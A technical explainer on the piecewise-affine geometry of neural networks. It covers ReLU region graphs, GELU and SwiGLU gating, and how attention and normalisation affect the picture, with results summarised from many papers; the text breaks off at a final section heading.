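Two networks can have the same number of regions arranged differently. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) studies the arrangement as a graph, with a node for each region and an edge between any two that share a face. Crossing a face switches exactly one unit on or off.

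For almost all weights, a region of a fully connected network has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the input dimension, however wide or deep the network is. The proof removes one unit's boundary at a time and counts how many regions and faces disappear. For example, three lines that cross in the plane to form seven regions are each cut into three pieces, giving nine edges. Each edge borders two regions, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6 neighbours per region, below the limit of 4. As a single layer gets wider, the average approaches 2d.

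Gaines and Bi also enumerated every region of small trained networks. With eight units in one layer and four inputs, they found 163 regions every time, which is r(8, 4). Larger networks came close to the limit on neighbours:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Average number of regions | Average neighbours | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 × 16 | 2,517 | 7.32 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 × 16 | 624,000 | 7.85 | 8 |
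| 5 | 1 × 16 | 6,885 | 9.02 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 × 16 | 5,030,000 | 9.80 | 10 |

The GPT-2-sized layer has 3,072 units, but an average region has at most 1,536 neighbours. In such a region, at least half of the units cannot switch alone, because their boundaries lie behind those of other units.

The regions are also close together relative to their number. In a single layer, a straight path crosses each hyperplane at most once, so any two of the 10⁷⁴⁸ regions are at most 3,072 crossings apart. For deeper networks, Gaines and Bi prove an upper limit on this distance that grows with width and depth but doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In the four-layer networks above, they estimated the longest distance between any two regions at 76 crossings with four inputs and 71 with five, although the five-input network had eight times as many regions. These estimates are rough because each is the midpoint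 between a lower and an upper bound.

In networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and California house prices, the regions that contained training points tended to have more neighbours in this graph than the average region. Gaines and Bi don't have a full explanation for this.

### How regions change during training

In their MNIST experiments, Hanin and Rolnick saw the number of regions fall slightly early in training and then recover. They speculate that a network may first learn broad patterns, which need only large regions, and later shrink its regions to fit individual examples.

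In *SplineCam*, Humayun and colleagues tracked the decision boundary of a classifier that separates Egyptian cats from tabbies, on two slices of its input space. The boundary barely moved between epochs 50 and 100. By epoch 150 it had shifted abruptly, and on one slice it had moved outside the plotted area. It stayed roughly in place from epoch 200 to 300. In a separate network trained on CIFAR-10, regions became denser around real images during training, whether or not the images were in the training set.

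They also trained two identical networks to reproduce outlines taken from a picture, one simple and one convoluted. The network trained on the convoluted outline ended up with many more regions, as we would expect if networks add regions where the function has to bend.

Qi and colleagues report the opposite, that networks use fewer regions as the task gets harder. They gave random labels to random points in the plane, trained a network with three layers of 32 units, and counted every region inside a square. All runs started with about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 epochs, the averages over five runs were:

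| Training points | Regions |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

The number of regions first rises with the number of points and then collapses. The collapse probably has more to do with failed training than with the difficulty of the task. The network has only about 2,300 weights and biases, far too few to memorise 10,000 random labels, and the figures in *Expressivity Saturation* show that it fails to form a useful decision boundary. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick also found that the count rose with memorisation until the task became too hard and training failed. The final count also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, it was 452 after 10,000 epochs with the usual optimiser (Adam) and 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent.

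Among tasks the network can learn, harder ones seem to produce more regions, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that harder tasks lead to fewer.

### Counting regions is not measuring nonlinearity

The number of regions limits what a network can represent. Along a straight line, a ReLU network has at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) affine pieces, so it cannot exactly match a function with more. But this limit is a poor guide to what training achieves. By this formula, a three-layer network needs at least five units to represent a function with 16 pieces. When Qi and colleagues trained networks on such functions, the networks needed 144 units to get a good fit. No network fit functions with 24 or 32 pieces well, even with 192 units.

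The number of regions also doesn't measure how much the function changes from one region to the next. For example, suppose 999 units each raise the slope of a line by one millionth, each at a different point between 0 and 1. The resulting function has 1,000 affine pieces, but its slope only rises from 1 to about 1.001, so its graph looks like a straight line. The ten-layer sawtooth has about as many pieces, 1,024, but its slope alternates between 1,024 and −1,024.

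*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) instead compares functions by a norm that reflects the size of the weights. The ten-layer sawtooth has a norm of at least 1,023 × 1,024, or about a million, whatever the depth of the network that represents it, and deep networks lose most of their advantage by this measure. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, also question whether the density of regions captures the nonlinearity that matters for learning.

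The total number of regions in a single feed-forward layer does not indicate what the layer has learned. Almost any choice of weights puts the hyperplanes in general position, so the layer has the same 4.3 × 10⁷⁴⁸ regions before and after training. Training changes where the boundaries lie, which regions the data falls into, and how much the maps differ from region to region.

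## What happens to the regions when the activation is GELU or SwiGLU?

A network of GELU units has no exact regions. Its output is smooth, so there are no boundaries where one affine map replaces another. Unless the network is affine everywhere, it isn't affine on any patch of its input space, however small. This follows because GELU is analytic, meaning it equals a convergent power series around every point, and a composition of analytic functions is analytic. An analytic function that matches an affine map throughout a ball matches it everywhere. The same argument applies to SiLU, the activation inside SwiGLU.

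A smooth network can still come close to a piecewise-affine one. How close depends on the inputs its units receive.

### GELU as an averaged gate

We can think of a ReLU unit's on/off state as a gate that multiplies its input z by 1 or 0. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, made the gate random. It is 1 when z exceeds a threshold drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This happens with probability Φ(z), so the average output is

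GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained competitive networks on handwritten digits and speech using only the random gate, with no other nonlinearity.

| z | ReLU(z) | GELU(z) | Gate value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.012 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 for GELU, undefined for ReLU |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 0.999 | 1.012 |

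The last two columns describe GELU. The gap between GELU and ReLU is |z|·Φ(−|z|), which is the same on both sides of zero. It peaks at about 0.17 near |z| = 0.75 and falls below 0.01 when |z| exceeds 2.7.

A network with GELU activations can be close to a spline or quite unlike one, depending on where its units' inputs fall. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) describes GELU as locally near-linear over most of its input range. The curved part is only a few units wide around zero, but a trained unit's inputs could all fall there. If the inputs followed a standard normal distribution, more than 99% would lie within 2.7 of zero. If the standard deviation were 10 instead, only 21% would.

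### Gate value and slope

When a ReLU unit is on, its output is its input z multiplied by a gate value of 1, and the slope of the output with respect to z is also 1. For GELU, the gate value is Φ(z), but the slope is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions.

At z = 1, GELU's gate value is 0.841 and its slope is 1.083. If z rises to 1.1, the output rises from 0.841 to 0.951. Extrapolating with the slope gives 0.950, while holding the gate at 0.841 gives 0.925.

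At each input, a GELU feed-forward layer therefore has two natural counterparts to the ReLU layer's single matrix W₂DW₁. If the diagonal of D holds the gate values, the matrix and its offset reproduce the layer's output exactly. If it holds the slopes, the matrix is the Jacobian, which predicts the effect of small changes to the input. When z is below about −0.75, a unit's gate value is positive but its slope is negative, so its term has opposite signs in the two matrices.

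Equivalent linear maps for whole language models hold the gates fixed at their values for one input, so they reproduce the output for that input but don't predict how the output would change with the input. These maps also aren't unique, unlike a ReLU region's map, because many matrices take a single input to the same output.

### A soft choice between regions

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, extended their spline theory to smooth activations by softening the choice between affine functions. ReLU(u) chooses the larger of 0 and u. Suppose we instead put a weight t on u and 1 − t on 0, so that the output is t·u. ReLU corresponds to choosing the t between 0 and 1 that makes t·u as large as possible. Balestriero and Baraniuk add a term for entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal, and maximise

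β·t·u + (1 − β)·H(t)

Here H(t) = −t·ln t − (1 − t)·ln(1 − t) is the entropy. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how hard the choice is, and is unrelated to the offsets β_r of the max-affine formula. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

t = σ(ηu), with η = β/(1 − β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The output u·σ(ηu) is the swish activation function, which other researchers had found by experiment.

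| β | η | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | ReLU |
| about 0.63 | 1.702 | close to GELU |
| ½ | 1 | SiLU, u·σ(u) |
| 0 | 0 | u/2, which is linear |

The GELU row uses an approximation from Hendrycks and Gimpel, u·σ(1.702u), which is never off by more than about 0.02.

We can apply the same softening to the power diagram of a whole layer. Each pattern gets a soft weight proportional to exp(−½ × (squared distance − centre weight)). At the point (2, 0) in the two-unit example, squared distance minus centre weight was −2, 2, 0 and 4 for the four patterns, so their soft weights are 0.644, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.032. The four wedges' maps have the values −3, 1, −4 and 0 at that point, and their weighted average is −2.79. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in the network also gives σ(1) − 4σ(2) = −2.79.

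A single SiLU layer is therefore an exact average over the maps of all patterns, including patterns that no input produces under ReLU. This result doesn't extend simply to deeper networks, because the next layer's activation acts on the averaged output.

Balestriero and Baraniuk model a layer's input as a sum of centres, one chosen for each unit, plus Gaussian noise. The soft weights are then the probabilities of the possible choices. Each unit's choice can be worked out separately only if the units' weight rows are perpendicular, so they tested a training penalty that pushes the rows towards being perpendicular. At the same learning rate, the penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 80.3% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.6% to 46.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This is weak evidence for the theory, since other researchers had already found that perpendicular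 weights help for reasons unrelated to splines.

The scale of the weights also affects how sharp a SiLU unit's gate is. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes the gate ten times sharper, whereas the same rescaling leaves a ReLU unit's function unchanged. *nGPT* (2024) is a transformer that keeps its vectors at length 1. With 1,024 dimensions, random unit vectors would give SiLU inputs with an average size of only about 0.025, where SiLU is almost exactly x/2, so nGPT multiplies these inputs by the square root of the number of dimensions.

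### Softening a trained network

Hu, Gamba and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, use β to alter trained ReLU networks without changing their weights. Swish lies below ReLU, so using it alone would lower every unit's output, and the shift would build up over many layers. They mix it with softplus, a smooth curve that lies above ReLU:

c·x·σ(βx/(1 − β)) + (1 − c)·(1 − β)·ln(1 + exp(x/(1 − β)))

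In the simplest version, c is ½ and the whole network uses a single β, chosen by search. The formula approaches ReLU as β approaches 1, and at β = 0 it is linear only if c = 1.

The best shared values of β were usually between 0.8 and 1, close to the ReLU end. At β = 0.9, the gate is nine times sharper than SiLU's. For the image classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the best value was 0.94, which raised accuracy only from 69.76% to 69.84%. The network evidently didn't depend on perfectly sharp corners, but this result is little evidence of how it would perform with the much softer GELU.

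A second version trains a separate β and c for each unit. Hu and colleagues report that, across 12 datasets, it raised the accuracy of two larger classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, by 8.59% and 8.34% over linear probing. Linear probing trains only a new final layer, so the comparison with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, is more informative. The gains over LoRA were 4.64% and 1.70%.

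They also report gains of 1,032.64% and 1,494.46% in robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker slightly alters the pixels. These are relative gains, and nearly all of the increase comes from ImageNet, where both networks started at 0.3%:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.10% → 14.83% | 4.43% → 7.90% | 0.30% → 9.30% | 4.94% → 10.68% |
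| ResNet-152 | 11.47% → 15.00% | 5.40% → 7.70% | 0.30% → 13.53% | 5.72% → 12.08% |

Accuracy roughly doubled on average but stayed low, and Hu and colleagues chose β on the benchmark itself.

Results for transformers were less consistent. An early version of the paper reported average gains of 2.43% for Swin-T and 3.33% for Swin-S, two image transformers, when ReLU replaced their GELU units. The June 2025 version reported a gain of 0.68% for Swin-T and a loss of 0.58% for Swin-S.

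### Gated units multiply two functions of the input

Softening changes how sharply a network moves between affine maps. Gated units also change what lies on either side. Each hidden unit in a SwiGLU layer has two weight rows, w and v. The first gives the gate input g = w·x and the second gives u = v·x. The unit outputs

SiLU(g)·u

and a third set of weights carries the results back to the residual stream.

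*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as models that use SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) adds Mistral. Google's PaLM and Gemma use gated units too, according to *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026).

When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the output is close to g·u. This is a product of two linear functions of x, which is quadratic. For example, with one input and both weights equal to 1, the output is 8.57 at x = 3 and 35.9 at x = 6, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the output.

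Making the gate harder or softer doesn't restore the affine maps. Replacing SiLU with ReLU gives a variant called ReGLU, which has exact regions with flat boundaries, but the function inside them is quadratic. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out that swish becomes x/2 at the soft extreme, and that a gated layer can then compute squares. The older gated linear unit (GLU), σ(g)·u, however, becomes affine when its gate is fully open, because σ(g) levels off at 1.

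Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared these designs in a transformer trained to fill in missing text. The gated layers had 2,048 hidden units instead of 3,072, to keep the number of parameters equal. The scores are the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better:

| Layer | Hidden unit | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(g) | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(g) | 1.679 |
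| Swish | SiLU(g) | 1.683 |
| GLU | σ(g)·u | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | g·u | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | ReLU(g)·u | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g)·u | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU(g)·u | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer has no activation function, so it is the same quadratic function everywhere and has no regions. It still achieves about two-thirds of the improvement from ReLU to GEGLU. Smoothing alone made no clear difference, since the three ungated layers are within 0.006 of each other and shorter repeated runs of the same designs varied by 0.003 to 0.005. Much of the benefit seems to come from multiplication, which a spline account of ReLU networks doesn't cover. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

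Multiplication also widens the difference between reproducing an output and predicting how it changes. Take a SwiGLU unit with g = 3 and u = 2, which outputs 5.72. If the input grows by 10%, so do g and u, and the output rises to 7.00. Holding the gate fixed predicts 6.29, and the Jacobian predicts 6.94. When the gate is fully open, neither factor is the natural one to hold fixed. Fixing g gives a linear function with row g·v and fixing u gives one with row u·w, and both reproduce the output.

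Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA*, derive how a SwiGLU unit responds to scaling. When the input grows by 1%, the output grows by about

2 + g·(1 − σ(g)) percent

When the input to a SwiGLU unit is scaled up by 1%, its output grows in magnitude by close to 2% if the gate's pre-activation g is large and positive, as expected of a quadratic function. The growth peaks at 2.28% when g = 1.278. It is exactly 1% at g = −1.278, where SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.278. A linear unit's output would grow by 1% at every input.

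### Where the units of trained models lie

SiLU has a wider curved zone than GELU. Its gap from ReLU peaks at 0.278 and doesn't fall below 0.01 until |g| reaches about 6.5. To know how well the on/off picture fits a trained model, we would need to measure how many of its units have inputs in this zone, as a share of the total.

The closest measurement comes from small models. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained SwiGLU language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters and recorded how often the gate input exceeded 0.88:

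| Model | Share of gate inputs above 0.88 | Their share of the squared size of SiLU(g)·u |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2.7% | 49% |
| 30 million parameters | 5.0% | 55% |

These figures don't show whether the rest of the gate inputs are near zero or far below it. But a gate input below −6.5 makes SiLU(g) smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, so such units contribute almost nothing unless u is very large. The inputs below 0.88 that supply the remaining half must therefore lie mostly in the curved zone. Some of the inputs above 0.88 are also in the curved zone, since σ(g) is only 0.71 at 0.88. In these small models, rounding every gate to on or off would misstate a large part of what the layer computes.

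Ge and colleagues also altered the trained models' gates. Removing the response to large positive inputs raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.40 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one. Capping the response raised it by only 0.03 and 0.12. A unit at its cap outputs a constant times u, which is linear in x, so these models' performance depended much more on open gates than on quadratic growth. Models trained from the start with a gate that rises to a peak at 0.88 and then falls towards zero came within about 0.12% of SwiGLU's loss. However, the smaller models were weak, with a perplexity of about 300.

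Evidence from larger models is patchier. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that a unit's output in Gemma 3 4B is usually near zero and occasionally very large. In the unit it plots, most large values occur when the gate is open, with u positive and negative about equally often. For an open gate, the output's gradient is g·v + u·w. If g and u have similar magnitudes, the unit should be most sensitive near the direction v + w when u is positive and v − w when u is negative. Measurements on 300 units in three layers roughly matched this prediction, which suggests that the largest outputs come from the quadratic part of the unit's range.

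*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between gate inputs and outputs for tokens that produce extremely large activations. In LLaMA-2-7B the similarity was 0.97, so SiLU nearly preserved the direction of the input vector. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.23, which means that the largest gate inputs were mostly negative and SiLU suppressed them. These measurements cover unusual tokens in one layer of each model, so we can infer little from them about ordinary text.

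Yuan and colleagues sorted the gate inputs of Llama-3.1-8B into three bands, divided at −1.278 and 1.278. They report how often inputs changed band during fine-tuning (a cumulative rate of about 14% under ordinary LoRA), but not how many inputs were in each band.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, found that the on/off states of GPT-2 Small's GELU units are informative about which tokens need nonlinear processing. A unit's state can be informative even well inside the curved zone. For example, at z = 0.5 a unit counts as on, but its gate value is only 0.69.

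## Do attention and normalisation break the piecewise-affine picture?

Yes, both do, even in a transformer that uses ReLU in every feed-forward layer. Each of those layers is still exactly piecewise affine in the vector it receives, but that vector is not a piecewise-affine function of the model's input.

### Normalisation turns flat boundaries into cones

A feed-forward unit has a flat boundary in the space of normalised vectors. To find its shape in the residual stream, write h for the stream vector, with d entries, mean μ and standard deviation s. We can absorb the learned scale and shift into the unit's weights w and bias b. With **1** for the vector of ones, the unit is on when

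w·(h − μ**1**)/s + b > 0

Since s is positive, we can multiply through by it, and the boundary is

w·(h − μ**1**) + b·s = 0

If b is zero, this is a flat hyperplane. Otherwise, write c for the centred vector h − μ**1**, so that s = ‖c‖/√d. The entries of c sum to zero, so only the part of w whose entries also sum to zero affects the product. Call that part w₀, and let θ be the angle between w₀ and c. Then w·c = ‖w₀‖‖c‖cos θ, the length ‖c‖ cancels, and the boundary is

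cos θ = −b / (√d·‖w₀‖)

These are the centred vectors at one fixed angle from w₀, which form a cone with its tip at the origin. If |b| is larger than √d·‖w₀‖, no angle satisfies the equation and the unit never switches. Real models add a tiny constant to the variance before taking the square root, which rounds off the tip.

Many newer models use *RMSNorm*, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The same derivation applies with h in place of c. With d = 2, w = (1, 0) and b = −1, for example, the boundary is at cos θ = 1/√2, so the unit is on within 45° of the positive first axis. It is off at (1, 2) and (1, −2) but on at their midpoint (1, 0), so the off region isn't convex.

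The function inside the on region isn't affine either. The unit's output is 0.265 at both (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). An affine function would also give 0.265 halfway between them, but the output there is 0.414.

In a high-dimensional stream the cones are nearly flat. With GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and a bias of −2‖w₀‖, the angle is about 86°, four degrees short of flat. Those four degrees reduce the share of random directions that switch the unit on from a half to about 2%, because almost all random directions are within a few degrees of perpendicular to w₀.

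Multiplying the stream by a positive number keeps it in the same cone. The scaling that changed the prediction of Black and colleagues' image classifier from cougar to cheetah therefore couldn't change the activation pattern of a feed-forward layer right after normalisation. It could change the patterns in later layers, since the stream would be larger relative to what this layer adds.

In normalisation, only the division breaks the piecewise-affine picture. Centring is linear, but *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) describes RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square, as projecting the data onto a sphere.

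Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, prove that RMSNorm becomes almost linear if its input vector has one extra entry with a large constant value M. That entry dominates the root mean square, so the divisor barely changes with the rest of the vector. Up to a fixed rescaling, RMSNorm multiplies the other entries h by 1/√(1 + ‖h‖²/M²). If ‖h‖ = 1 and M = 10, this factor is about 0.995. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, needs two extra entries that sum to zero.

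### Attention multiplies functions of the input

An attention head compares a query q from the current position with a key k_j from each position j it can attend to. The attention weights are the softmax of the scores q·k_j/√d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, and each weight multiplies a value v_j from position j. The output is linear in the values if the attention weights are held fixed, but because these weights depend on the input, the output is a smooth function that is generally not affine on any patch of the input space, for the same reason as GELU.

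A one-dimensional head shows the difference. Its query, key and value all equal the input, the current token is x, and one earlier token is 0. The scores are x² and 0, so the output is x/(1 + e^(−x²)). At x = 1 this is 0.731. If the attention weights are frozen at their x = 1 values, the predicted output at x = 2 is 1.462, but the true output is 1.964. The head's slope at x = 1 is 1.124, while the frozen map's slope is 0.731. The same gap exists between GELU's gate value and its slope, and it affects every equivalent linear map that freezes attention.

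### Sharp attention selects a key

Dividing the scores by a temperature τ below 1 makes attention sharper, and as τ approaches zero, all the attention weight goes to the key with the highest score. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, show that this limit divides the space of queries into a power diagram. The score q·k_j is linear in q, with slope k_j and no offset, so the formula used for a ReLU layer gives the keys as the diagram's centres and their squared lengths as its weights.

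If all keys have the same length, the key nearest to the query has the highest score. Otherwise, longer keys have an advantage. For example, with keys at 1 and 3 on a line, a query of 1 equals the first key but scores higher with the second. A third key at 2 would never have the highest score alone, because the key at 3 scores higher for positive queries and the key at 1 scores higher for negative ones.

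This differs from a ReLU layer in two ways. First, with the keys and values fixed, the output is constant inside each cell and usually jumps at the boundary, whereas a ReLU layer's output is continuous. Second, the boundaries are flat only while the keys are fixed. In a real model the keys also depend on the text, so when the whole text varies, setting two scores equal gives a quadratic equation, so the boundaries curve.

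Ordinary softmax gives the largest weight to the same key as sharp attention, but it also puts some weight on the others. Su and Liu bound the resulting error in the output by

D·(N − 1)·e^(−δ/τ)

where N is the number of tokens, δ is the lead of the top score over the runner-up, and D is the largest distance from the selected value to any other. Standard attention has τ = 1 when the scores include the factor 1/√d_k. With 1,024 tokens, the bound falls below 1% of D only when the lead exceeds about 11.5, which gives the top key 100,000 times the weight of any other. The error can be small with a much smaller lead if most keys score far below the runner-up.

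Su and Liu also count regions in an idealised transformer with sharp attention, fixed context keys, ReLU layers and no normalisation. With H heads per block, L blocks and a d-dimensional stream, the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to N to the power min(H, d − 1)·L, where N is the text length. With GPT-2 Small's 12 heads and 12 blocks, the exponent is 144, so doubling a long text would multiply the maximum by about 2 × 10⁴³. As with the sawtooth, reaching this growth requires specially chosen weights.

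### Which piecewise-affine functions can a transformer imitate?

A transformer can approximate piecewise-affine functions without being piecewise affine itself. Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, use attention to compute a maximum, which is the core operation of a MASO. If a list of numbers serves as both the scores and the values, attention that puts all its weight on the highest score returns the largest number. Softmax attention returns a weighted average that approaches the maximum as we multiply the scores by a larger factor λ. For a list of two numbers, the error is at most 0.278/λ.

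Three transformer blocks can reproduce one layer of maxima this way on any bounded set of inputs, as long as each maximum compares no more functions than there are tokens. Reproducing a ReLU network with D hidden layers takes 3D + 1 blocks. The result is exact with sharp attention, and with softmax the error can be made as small as we like.

Gu and colleagues extend this to every continuous piecewise-affine function, but their general construction uses far more blocks than necessary. The two-unit network f has four regions and two inputs, which we can supply as two tokens of one number each. The general construction turns f into a transformer with 3,069 blocks, while treating f as a ReLU network gives a transformer with four.

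They also derive a lower bound on the number of regions that grows exponentially with depth. For four tokens of one number each, 12 sufficiently wide blocks can approximate a function with at least 7.9 million regions. These regions belong to the approximated function, since a softmax transformer has none of its own. Their transformers also omit normalisation, and the results show that suitable weights exist without showing that training finds them.

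### The output layer as a power diagram

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, try to assign meanings to the regions of a trained model. They start at the output layer, where token j gets the score W_j·z + b_j for a final vector z. The token with the highest score is the one whose cell contains z in a power diagram with centres W_j/2 and weights b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4. These centres are half those in the earlier formula for a layer, but both choices give the same cells. This description is exact for any transformer with an affine output layer, because softmax doesn't change which score is highest. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one token's cell, and a category such as "pet" as a union of cells.

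They tested whether this helps a linear classifier separate animal words from plant words. On Microsoft's Phi-2, the new definition had an error of 11.1%, compared with 12.1% and 14.5% for two earlier definitions of a concept, but the standard deviation across runs was about five percentage points. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, one of the earlier definitions did better, with an error of 8.7% against 10.8% for the new one. The new definition adds the coordinate ‖centre‖² − weight to each token, which simplifies to −b_j, where b_j is the token's output bias. Gemma 2 has no output biases, so this coordinate is always zero.

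Ma and Wolfinger also look for hierarchies, such as "dog" under "animal", using a *domination score*: the weight of token j minus the weight of token k, minus the squared distance between their centres. They state that if this score is positive, k's cell lies inside j's. That can't be true of a non-empty cell, because cells don't overlap. Take centres 0 and 1 on a line, with weights 4 and 0. The score is 3, but the point 10 still belongs to the second cell. A positive score shows only that k's centre lies on j's side of the boundary between them.

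The score can still be a useful statistic. Without biases it equals ½(W_j·W_k − ‖W_k‖²), so it compares the two tokens' similarity with the length of one token's vector. Measured against the average for random tokens, it identified hierarchical relations in Phi-2 with 59% to 88% accuracy across four categories, compared with about 51% for a random baseline. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, accuracy ranged from 45% to 92%.

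### Does RMSNorm preserve the regions?

Ma and Wolfinger extend the regions into the model's interior by proving that a transformer with piecewise-affine activations is piecewise affine when its input is a single token. A single token can attend only to itself, so each attention weight is 1 and attention is linear. Their formula leaves out normalisation. In a remark after the proof, they acknowledge that RMSNorm isn't affine, but claim that it keeps each vector in the region established by the preceding computations.

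This is true in a narrow sense, since a later step can't change which units were on in an earlier one. RMSNorm also preserves the sign of w·h, so it doesn't change which of the next layer's units are on if they have no bias, but it can if they have one. The unit above, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1, would be on at (3, 4) without RMSNorm, because 3 − 1 is positive. RMSNorm reduces the first entry to 0.85, which turns the unit off. At (0.5, 0), the unit would be off without RMSNorm, and RMSNorm turns it on.

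Removing all the biases doesn't rescue the theorem. For a single token, the first attention layer changes the stream from h to h + Mh/rms(h), where M is a fixed matrix and rms(h) is the root mean square. A unit in the first feed-forward layer then has its boundary where

w·h + (w·Mh)/rms(h) = 0

This is generally a curved surface in the space of token vectors, neither a plane nor a cone. So the single-token theorem holds for a transformer without normalisation, but not for the models Ma and Wolfinger tested. Phi-2 is further from the remark's assumptions because it uses LayerNorm and biases.

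One approach to smooth activations is to replace the original network with a ReLU network that matches it closely on a dataset. Many such networks would match equally well, each with its own regions, so the trained model doesn't determine a unique partition.

### Reading a hidden vector without its context

For longer texts, Ma and Wolfinger split each attention update into the part a token would get by attending only to itself and a remainder from the other tokens. They picture the remainder as moving the token's hidden vector from one region of the single-token network to another. Their *Geometric Lens* interprets a hidden vector by setting the remainder to zero in all later layers and running the rest of the model to see which token it predicts.

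They tested it on prompts that describe a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then ask which city the Louvre is in. The models usually answered with one of the two irrelevant cities. Ma and Wolfinger instead took an answer from layer 20, a choice based on an earlier example, and compared three methods. Logit Lens applies the output layer directly to the hidden vector, and Patchscopes inserts the vector into a separate prompt. Averaging their results over three sets of prompts, about Paris, London and Berlin, gives these rates of correct answers:

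| Model | Normal output | Logit Lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0% | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 9% | 2% | 26% |

The lens recovers the true answer more often than the alternatives in every model. This is evidence that hidden vectors can hold facts that the final answer does not reflect, but not that the model is piecewise affine. The method runs the real model, with its normalisation and smooth activations, and would work the same way if no regions existed.

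### Massive activations and distance from boundaries

A few entries of the residual stream often grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose that these *massive activations* move inputs away from region boundaries, so that small changes to the input switch fewer units.

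Their theorem covers ReLU networks with skip connections. The distance from a vector x to a unit's boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so if one entry dominates x and the unit gives that entry enough weight, increasing the entry increases the distance. The theorem requires every unit to give the entry enough weight, which is demanding. If a unit had 768 weights of equal size, the entry's magnitude would have to be nearly 28 times the norm of the rest of x.

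To test the idea, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest four or six entries to zero in three trained transformers. They measured *local complexity*, the number of unit boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of the input as it passes through the network. They also measured how often predictions stayed the same under an adversarial attack, which makes small changes designed to alter the output:

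| Model | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 71.9% → 59.4% | 39.8% → 21.9% | 48 → 62 |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | 63.5% → 26.0% | 59.4% → 2.0% | 12 → 43 |
| Pythia 160M | 41.2% → 21.1% | 6.6% → 1.0% | 2,483 → 3,256 |

Zeroing the same number of random entries changed little, so the massive entries do matter. But removing them also damages the models' ordinary accuracy, and some of the lost stability may come from that damage. During the training of Pythia 1.4B, massive activations grew as local complexity fell and robustness rose. This fits the proposal but doesn't establish the cause. Even with its massive activations intact, Pythia 160M had thousands of boundaries crossing each small neighbourhood.

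Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory omits attention and normalisation. Normalisation changes the mechanism considerably, because it gives every vector about the same length before the learned rescaling. When one entry grows, normalisation therefore shrinks all the others, along with any small change an attacker makes to them, and the growing entry can't keep pushing the normalised vector further from the boundaries. With 768 dimensions and a stream vector of length 1,000, a change of length 1 in the other entries shrinks to about 0.03. This shrinking alone could make a model more robust and reduce the number of boundaries nearby.

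Ni and colleagues' argument implies that a massive entry that stays nearly constant from token to token would also make normalisation itself nearly affine. Fahradyan and colleagues found massive entries at every token in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models they examined. Earlier research found them at only a few tokens in LLaMA-2, so the argument would not apply to most tokens in that model.

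## What does the view predict that could turn out to be false?

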